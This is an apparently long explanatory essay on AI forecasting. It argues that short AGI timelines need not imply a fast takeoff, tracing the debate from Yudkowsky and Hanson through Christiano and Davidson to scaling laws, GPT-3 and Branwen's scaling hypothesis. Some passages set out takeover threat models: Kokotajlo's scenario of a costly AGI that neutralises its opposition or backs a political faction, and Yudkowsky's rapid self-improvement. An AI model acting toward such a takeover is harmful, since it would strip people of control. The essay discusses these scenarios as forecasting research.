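# Short AI timelines without fast takeoff: how scaling after GPT-3 separated two forecasts

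## What timelines and takeoff measure, and why continuous does not mean slow

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being very useful economically to being AGI, and then surpasses human ability. Anyone planning for advanced AI wants to know both how many years remain and how much warning there will be in the last of those years.

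Forecasters have often treated when AGI will arrive and how suddenly it will arrive as a single question. Before 2020, a common argument held that researchers might be only a few key insights away from AGI, in which case it could come soon and would come abruptly. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, capability seemed to rise steadily with the computing power developers used. Many forecasters came to expect AGI soon for that reason, and some of their models predicted gradual progress. Whether a short timeline implies a sudden arrival is partly a question of logic, and loose vocabulary makes it harder to answer.

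AGI here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. Other definitions are looser. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), for example, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A forecaster who adopts a looser definition can shorten their timeline and lengthen their takeoff without changing how fast they expect AI to improve. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind, which exaggerates the time they expect between AGI and superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially everything).

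A short timeline puts AGI within roughly 10 to 15 years of the forecast. A prediction of AGI in 2038 would therefore count as a long timeline if made in 2020 but a short one if made in 2026.

### Where to start and stop the clock

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

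His measure of takeoff starts only when AI reaches human level, so it could be the same whether weaker AI had remade whole industries over the previous thirty years or done almost nothing. Both endpoints are also vague, as Cotra points out, and it is hard to specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming something it can do in the world. She prefers to ask how fast physical technology will advance once AI automates all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, measured in years of progress at the old human pace per calendar year.

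In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by growth in world economic output. He defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. He expected a slow takeoff, mainly because somebody should manage to build a slightly worse AGI first.

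Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than recent economic growth. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compared each historical doubling time with the next. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. All five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of about 2 to 3. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the agricultural revolution.

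A toy model from Christiano's reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how a small difference in AI growth can change the test's result. The model assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total had risen from about 1.01 to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a complete four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 0.5, and the total has risen from about 1 to 1.5 over the previous four years. Even with ordinary growth of 3% a year, that rise falls short of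 a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, although AI output grew just as smoothly.

In practice, people and AI systems working together produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which makes a slow result more likely. Even so, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50% in his reply. Most of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. Two forecasters could therefore expect almost the same decade, but one would call the takeoff fast and the other slow.

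### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejected economic growth as a measure of either one. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but different capabilities might cause each, after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to coincide needs to explain why.

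Kokotajlo gives several ways in which control could shift before economic growth accelerates. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless for replacing ordinary workers, yet a single copy might be enough to act as the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the world economy may require new products, factories and long fights with established firms, while a political or military takeover could be quicker. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems off the market. He cites European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and it supports only the claim that power can shift before output does.

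Two imagined futures illustrate the objection. In the first, weaker AI earns a great deal of money and small failures alarm everybody, but new technology takes years to spread. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period at around 30%. Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff, even though people had plenty of time to see it coming. In the second, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and scales up existing designs until it has an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opposition. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the test classes the takeoff as slow, even though the contest ended before the growth began.

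Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures have served as warnings, whether the AI systems in use differ from one another, how alarmed people are, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has already become. He concedes that this definition has no precise criteria for settling who was right. That is a drawback, since two observers could see the same events and still disagree about which kind of takeoff had occurred. His argument is strong against relying on GDP as a warning but weaker against using it to score forecasts afterwards.

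Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the number of years between two capability milestones, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%. He weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people received for doing it. AI could readily automate a task if the switch would be profitable, organisations could make it within a year if they gave it priority, and there was enough computing power to run a replacement for every person doing the task.

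The 20% mark corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour. Davidson admits that this starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might take AI past 5%, and at 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

This measure also has weaknesses. The share of tasks AI could automate is hard to observe, and new tasks keep appearing that did not exist in 2020. The measure also leaves out how long adoption takes. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between his two capability milestones, but about ten years between AI actually being used in 20% of economic tasks and in more than 95%, provided that AGI does what people intend. His measure also ends at AGI, where Bostrom's begins. He guessed separately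 that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

### A smooth curve can be steep

All three measures concern speed, which is separate from continuity. Progress is continuous when capability follows its earlier trend, and discontinuous when it jumps many years ahead of that trend at once.

Suppose a score for AI capability has been doubling every month and continues to do so. It grows 4,096-fold in a year but only about 2.3% on a typical day, and each day's score is predictable from the earlier trend. If AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work scores 1 and AGI scores 10,000, the takeoff from one to the other is continuous but takes only a little over 13 months. If the score doubles every year instead, progress is equally continuous, but the takeoff takes a little over 13 years. If that slower-growing score jumped 32-fold overnight,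 equal to five years of progress, and then resumed its old pace, the takeoff would be discontinuous but would still last more than eight years.

The 10,000 is Davidson's best guess at the gap between his two milestones, measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). In a companion post, he judged that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. The gap would close in just under six years at fivefold growth and in two years at a hundredfold. Even assuming no discontinuities, he put the chance of takeoff taking less than a year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%.

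Everyday usage blurs the difference between continuous and slow takeoff. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that "slow" had come to mean "smooth", when its author had long taken it to mean more calendar time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI came to describe the arrival of AGI as a continuous process of small improvements. This view concerns the shape of progress and doesn't specify how many years it will take. OpenAI had earlier written that even a transition that starts slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

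### Four ways to combine the answers

Forecasters have given all four combinations of answers on timelines and takeoff, as we would expect if the two questions are separate. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has a short timeline and a fast takeoff, with a superhuman coder, an AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of one another in 2027. Davidson's 2023 model has a long timeline and a takeoff that is fast in the ordinary sense of the word. Its median date for AGI was 2043, twenty years away, and its median takeoff lasted three years. Christiano is the usual example of a long timeline and a slow takeoff, since he expected both longer timelines and a smoother takeoff when he popularised the term "slow takeoff".

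Cotra attributes the combination of short timelines and slow takeoff to many people who are not much worried about extinction. They expect AGI very soon but think it will take very long to transform the physical world. She names none of them and does not share their view. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought this combination was the safest. That is a preference, and a person can hold it while forecasting something else.

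These forecasters measure takeoff speed differently, so the grid is less precise than it looks. A takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test could complete both its four-year doubling and its one-year doubling within five years, which is not much longer than Davidson's "fast" takeoff of three years.

### How two beliefs can share a cause

Forecasts of early AI and sudden takeoff often went together because both followed from a shared belief. Imagine a village that can be reached only by a bridge. Villagers who think the bridge is closed expect the post to be late and the shop to run out of bread, so the people who expect one mostly expect the other, even though late post doesn't cause a bread shortage. Once everyone learns that the bridge is open, a villager may still expect late post because the postman is ill, but that is no reason to expect the shop to run out of bread.

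The assumption of a missing insight linked short timelines to fast takeoff. If one undiscovered idea accounts for most of the remaining difficulty of AGI, somebody might find it any year, which makes an early date more plausible. Finding it would also remove most of the difficulty at once, so progress would jump.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A forecaster gives even odds that such an insight is missing. If it is, she puts 60% on early AGI and 80% on a sudden arrival. If it is not, she puts 20% on each. Within each case, she treats date and suddenness as independent. Overall, she puts 40% on early AGI and 26% on AGI that is both early and sudden. If she learned only that AGI would come early, her probability of a sudden arrival would be 26/40, or 65%. If she learned only that it would come late, it would be 40%. The date is evidence about suddenness only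 because it is evidence about whether the insight is missing. Once she is convinced that no such insight is missing, her probability of a sudden arrival is 20% whether AGI comes early or late.

This removes only the link between timelines and takeoff that depended on the insight, and others may remain. In Davidson's model, AGI that is easier to build tends to arrive earlier and after a shorter takeoff. Altman expected the opposite, that a shorter timeline would make a slow takeoff more likely because less unused computing power would have built up for AI to suddenly use.

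## How a missing insight linked early AGI to a sudden one (2008 to 2019)

The idea that AGI depends on a missing insight recurs in a debate that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began in late 2008. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. Hanson, an economist, expected growth to speed up across the whole economy. They argued far more about how AGI would arrive than about when.

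### Cascades, cycles and insight

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) described three ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden gain. In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible, and so on. His main example is the human brain. People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes and separated only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ greatly. He guessed that modelling other minds led our ancestors to better models of themselves, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit the rest. Natural selection worked no faster than before, but it reached a run of easy improvements that never started in chimpanzees.

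Yudkowsky admitted that this was a guess from a single example of a process very different from human thought. The example shows that a steady search can produce very uneven results, but it can't show that AI research has a similar run of easy improvements ahead of it.

In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

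The first self-sustaining reaction had a k of 1.0006. If a reactor starts with a million fissions and each generation causes the next, a k of 0.9994 leaves about 2,500 fissions in the 10,000th generation. A k of 1.0006, only about 0.12 per cent higher, produces about 400 million. The number of fissions changes gradually in both cases, but anyone who had extrapolated from the first 56 layers would have been badly wrong about the effect of the 57th.

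In AI, k corresponds to the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky conceded that the comparison is inexact, since a self-improving AI can't keep making the same improvement to the same line of code. It would have to find something new each time, so its growth would be bumpier than a reactor's.

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He contrasts it with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers, without the understanding of addition that would cover every case at once. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would give them no further advantage, so they never evolve it.

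He concluded that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain "discontinuous advantages" over those without them. He also expected an AI's progress to jump once it could do AI theory. Both claims are about how much would change once the insight or ability arrived, and neither implies that it would arrive soon.

One reader commented under the post that Hanson could accept the whole reactor story and agree that a cycle can cause a discontinuity, but that Yudkowsky hadn't shown where Hanson's reasoning went wrong. The objection is fair, because Fermi had a theory precise enough to identify the critical layer, and nobody had a comparably precise theory for AI.

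### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2013, and what he left open

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the question more precise by asking what return an AI would get from reinvesting its thinking in better algorithms or more computing power. He sketched three scenarios using k as a metaphor.

If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. This could happen if each further gain needs exponentially more work, so that w units of work yield only log w units of improvement. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding that gain to the original effort raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. If k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is quick, there is an intelligence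 explosion.

The speed of each round matters as much as k does. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because the reaction depended on these late neutrons to grow, it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosion therefore relies on improvements that an AI can make quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

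His evidence came partly from evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve than the last, natural selection should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also pointed out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

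Yudkowsky thought that most growth curves without an explosion did not fit history. He was confident that AI would "go FOOM", his phrase for very rapid self-improvement, but did not claim to know the rate. He left open whether early growth would be smooth or jerky. He added that smooth growth might not be much comfort, since the physics of a heap of uranium is continuous too.

Yudkowsky insisted that nobody could know the date: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated in 1988 that a computer would match the human brain at a hundred trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of Moravec's schedule, but human-level AI did not follow. Even if hardware were the main obstacle, he argued, nobody knew how much of it an AGI would need.

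Yudkowsky did have a median date, 45 years earlier than that of his fellow researcher Carl Shulman, though both men had very wide ranges. His timeline was therefore much shorter than Shulman's, but not necessarily short in absolute terms.

### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson thought AI would improve by accumulating many small pieces of knowledge and many separate tools, and that no single idea about intelligence would account for most of the progress. On this view, a team that finds one piece gains a small lead and still depends on everyone else for the rest. Its advantage can't become very large unless it finds thousands of pieces that nobody else has.

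Yudkowsky sketched the economic side of this position and attributed it to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation. The argument is that world output has grown roughly exponentially for decades while billions of people reinvested their discoveries, so the economy behaves as if k were slightly above 1. A single AI would contribute only a tiny part of all research, and replacing brains with chips would not obviously change the pattern. But past growth came from people whose brains stayed the same, so it is poor evidence about researchers who can improve their own minds.

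The gradual change Hanson predicted would still be very fast, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that he also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and that this came to look less likely as machine learning progressed much faster than brain uploading. Copying a brain would not require a theory of how intelligence works, so Hanson's route to AGI could do without the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

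### Christiano's slightly worse version

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate in 2018 with *Takeoff speeds*. He expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI before anyone built a very powerful one, and he argued that the worse one would already transform the world.

Investors have a reason to fund less capable AI first. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce, Christiano imagines a project that can raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would collect six months of enormous profits.

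The research group AI Impacts made a related argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the better gun. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps, but the new gun is also far more expensive, so value for money doesn't jump much. If AGI has a similar threshold, developers have the same reason to spend heavily on reaching it early.

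Christiano then replied to the claim that AGI needs a "secret sauce", a missing ingredient without which AI is not much use. He said that technologies have not usually worked this way and past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He saw no reason for AGI to depend on them more. AI Impacts had verified only around five cases of a technology jumping more than ten years ahead of its trend, and knew of several other likely ones. The group added that society has invented many simple things without a jump, so even if intelligence turned out to be simple, that alone would be weak evidence that its discovery would be sudden.

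In one variant of the argument, AI becomes vastly more useful once it is universal, meaning that it can keep learning until it can do almost anything. Christiano answered that if universality is so useful, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. The first universal AI would then be rather weak and improve from there.

He considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees are almost useless at science and engineering, and a modest change to their brains produced people who are good at both. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for usefulness. It can steadily improve the traits it selects for while some other ability changes abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they should find whatever would have made a chimpanzee more useful long before they build the equivalent of a person.

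This answer assumes that such intermediate improvements exist. The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, raised the question of whether any simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. This moved the post's author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter thought the argument deserved more weight, reasoning that if no such change exists, our ancestors went through a fairly sharp transition, and we should expect one by default as developers train larger neural networks on more data.

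Christiano treated the self-improvement argument like the others, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a nuclear reactor behaves very differently depending on whether k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below or above 1.

A slightly worse version of a technology isn't always useful. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns with nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows, but people could use them, and they improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. A nuclear weapon that lacks one essential part produces no nuclear explosion, not even a small one. Powered flight also came suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it, which is unlikely to be true of something as valuable as AGI. A sudden AGI would therefore need either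 one breakthrough that accounts for nearly all the progress or several that are useless until somebody combines them. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument.

### A toy model of the link

A simple model, which none of these writers proposed, shows when a missing insight makes AGI both early and sudden. Suppose that n insights remain before AGI and that researchers find them at random, at an average rate of r a year. Each insight closes 1/n of the gap between current AI and AGI in a single jump, and the expected wait for AGI is n/r years.

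| Insights remaining (n) | Insights found per year (r) | Expected wait (n/r) | Gap closed by each insight (1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 years | 50% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 100 years | 5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 50 years | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 10 years | 5% |

If researchers find one insight every five years, AGI is a century away if it needs 20 more insights and a decade away if it needs 2. With only 2 remaining, each jump is also ten times as large. A forecaster who is confident about the rate but unsure how many insights remain should therefore expect AGI to be more sudden if it arrives early.

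If AGI requires two more insights and researchers find one every 25 years, it will take 50 years. The slow pace doesn't make each jump smaller, so a sudden takeoff can be far off. If AGI instead requires 20 insights and researchers find two a year, it will arrive in small steps over only 10 years.

Having few insights left also makes the date harder to predict relative to the expected wait. If n insights remain and researchers find r per year on average, the standard deviation of the wait is √n/r. At one insight every five years, the expected wait for two insights is 10 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years. For 20 insights, the expected wait is 100 years, with a standard deviation of about 22 years. When two remain, there is a 26% chance that researchers will find both within five years.

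The link between early and sudden AGI depends on insights arriving at the same rate however many are needed. That is questionable, because big ideas may be harder to find than small ones. Suppose an idea that closes half the gap takes five years to find, and one that closes a twentieth of it takes six months. Then 2 large insights and 20 small ones both take 10 years, so the expected date doesn't indicate how suddenly AGI will arrive.

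The model also assumes that each insight is useful by itself. If AGI resembles a nuclear weapon and nothing works until all 20 insights are in place, finding one every five years still takes a century, but the whole gap closes when the last one is found. The model also leaves out the effect of AI on AI research. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that in a continuous takeoff, AI starts to speed up research before it reaches human level. For a given difficulty of AI research, the gradual path would then reach AGI sooner, which reverses the old pairing of early AGI with a sudden takeoff.

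### Who expected both

Some people did state the link directly. In his undated talk *The number of insights before superintelligence*, Tim Tyler said that if a sudden theoretical breakthrough is enough, superintelligent machines could appear at almost any time, and rapid change becomes more likely. If they need a long engineering effort instead, he said, their date is easier to predict and their impact will probably be more spread out.

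Tyler expected the long effort. He pointed to speech recognition, where hardware did not fully explain the slow progress. He couldn't rule out a breakthrough, since the brain consists largely of simple cells that researchers might learn to imitate, but he thought the history of the field gave little reason to expect one. He therefore accepted the link between early and sudden AGI, but concluded that machine intelligence was not close and would not suddenly gain a massive advantage over people.

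Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff and refused to name a decade. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a remark that people at MIRI tended to think AGI was more likely to be novel and "dependent on new insights". That belief doesn't imply an early date and could just as well be a reason to expect a long wait. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and relatively long timelines, which fits the pairing as Tyler's forecast does. Moravec had reached his forecast by extrapolating hardware trends, without relying on a missing insight.

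None of these people both confidently predicted early AGI and expected it to arrive suddenly. Tyler came closest, but his claim was conditional. He said that if a breakthrough is all that is missing, AGI could come soon and would probably come abruptly. A handful of writers is too small a sample to tell how many other people forecast both, but it does show that the combined view was not universal, even among those who took sudden takeoff most seriously.

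AI Impacts also explained how believing in one simple algorithm could lead to two different forecasts. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, progress might jump when somebody does, a possibility the researcher Steven Byrnes still defended in 2025. If researchers already have it, they probably only need enough hardware, and people would traditionally expect progress from hardware to be continuous. The group thought it plausible that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already the algorithm and needed only more hardware and some adjustment.

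## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis (2020)

If deep learning was already the right algorithm and needed only more hardware, existing designs should keep improving as developers gave them more computing power. OpenAI researchers tested this on language models in two papers in 2020.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by giving a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Researchers score it by its loss, which for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 13.5% gives a loss of 2, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of 0. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

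### How loss falls with compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most were Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. They found that loss, L, falls as a power of training compute, C:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. The equation applies when developers choose the best model size for their compute budget and have enough data. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

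Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 2 would fall to 1.78, and the typical probability the model gives the right token would rise from 13.5% to 16.8%. The next factor of ten cuts the loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The returns were poor but steady, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them running out at the upper end of their range.

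The shape of the network made little difference. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Within the Transformer family, then, most of the improvement came from size, data and compute rather than from design.

The equation summarises measurements and has no accepted theory behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because different experiments can give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line had to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They found that their own equations conflicted at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) They thought the 10,000 estimate could be wrong by a factor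 of ten in either direction.

### Chinchilla changed the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute.

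Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss at intermediate points, where the learning rate was still high. A run scheduled to end at one of those points would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

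Chinchilla, a model trained to test this recipe, used the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to Gopher's 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. By the same recipe, a model the size of GPT-3 should have trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, not the 300 billion that GPT-3 used.

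Loss still followed a power law after this correction, though Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove. They also noticed a slight curve at large compute budgets, which suggested that the best models might be even smaller than their fit predicted.

Chinchilla is also an example of a new idea improving models when scaling already works. Developers had spent two years using the wrong ratio of model size to training data, and correcting it produced a better model with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla's performance was ahead of what professional forecasters had expected for June 2023. But the correction was not a key insight of the kind that would remove a large part of the remaining difficulty of AGI.

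### GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) introduced GPT-3. The model has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

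The GPT-3 team kept GPT-2's architecture, which dates from 2018, with one change to how the network relates tokens to one another. They trained models of eight sizes, and the power law held over two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations.

GPT-3 could also learn from its prompt, often doing a new task after seeing a few examples, with no change to its parameters. Developers had usually adapted language models to new tasks by training them further on thousands of examples. In one test, GPT-3 had to remove stray punctuation and spaces from inside a word. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and about 67% with a hundred.

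Nobody had designed a mechanism for this ability. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of it, and the team had guessed that it would grow with scale. They could not tell whether GPT-3 really learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training, although they thought artificial puzzles like this one were probably new to it.

GPT-3's results were uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% and beat systems trained specifically for the task. But when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure text prediction would hit limits, and they suggested adding images, human feedback or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

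Many readers were unimpressed by GPT-3. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had written a lot about GPT-2, called it "just a bigger GPT-2". By contrast, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Both reactions rest on the fact that GPT-3 was a bigger GPT-2. If that was the only difference, its new abilities had not required a new idea.

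### Branwen's argument

The independent writer Gwern Branwen built a general argument on that fact in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May 2020 that he later expanded.

Based on other companies' large models, he had expected returns from scaling to begin to diminish by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss was still falling at the predicted rate.

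He estimated that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million, which was a lot for a machine learning project but very little for a government. Models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. Even scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. GPT-3 was also crude, learning only from text and reading only a short passage at a time, so developers had many known ways to improve it.

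GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples with a simple network, lots of varied text and enough compute. Researchers had widely believed that this would need special architectures. Branwen took the result as support for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks reach general intelligence when they are large enough and trained on enough varied data.

A model trained to predict text first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. The remaining errors are harder to fix, and learning to fix them could lead to intelligence because it helps to understand what the text describes. For example, knowing about freezers helps a model predict what happens to ice cream in one, and knowing how schemers behave helps it predict what one will say next at a dinner party. Branwen reasoned that a model able to predict text as well as a person could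 take over any job that consists of writing text.

He had long found this argument too neat, because a model might need more text than exists or use all its capacity memorising facts. GPT-3 persuaded him because it was evidence that the process works at a scale people can afford.

Branwen also defended Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky had used Moravec's hardware forecast as a cautionary example, because brain-scale supercomputers had arrived without human-level AI. Moravec had written in 1998 that such machines would be used for work like physics simulations, and that AI researchers would have to wait until the 2020s, when that much computing power would be cheap.

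In its strong form, the hypothesis applies once researchers have found an architecture that keeps improving with scale, so ideas still mattered in getting to that point. Branwen thought researchers had already found one. He contrasted the hypothesis with the view he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that AGI would require researchers to "find the right algorithms" one brain function at a time. He guessed that DeepMind's approach would take another decade or two.

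He admitted that his argument had a large gap, because the curve predicts a future model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. In an imagined dialogue, he answered "I don't know" when asked what abilities a further 30% improvement would bring. He knew of nobody else who did, and of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did.

### What now decides the date

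The older argument was that AGI could come soon because somebody might find the missing insight in any year. If scale is enough, the arrival date depends instead on how much compute AGI needs and how quickly developers can afford it.

In a footnote, Branwen worked through an extrapolation that he called irresponsible. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's. On the fitted curve, closing that gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, developers would reach that amount in 2027, although he noted that most people expected the trend to break down soon.

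He also made a slower forecast. The training run would cost about $10 trillion in 2020, but the cost of a given level of performance was halving every 16 months, thanks to better hardware and algorithms. By 2038 it would be down to about $1 billion. The same assumptions give an earlier date if somebody is willing to pay more:

| Largest affordable training run | Fall in cost needed from 2020 | Year |
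|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10,000-fold | 2038 |
| $10 billion | 1,000-fold | 2033 |
| $100 billion | 100-fold | 2029 |

The dates in the first and last rows are nine years apart only because the budgets differ. Neither date requires a breakthrough, though new algorithms still contribute through a series of small efficiency gains.

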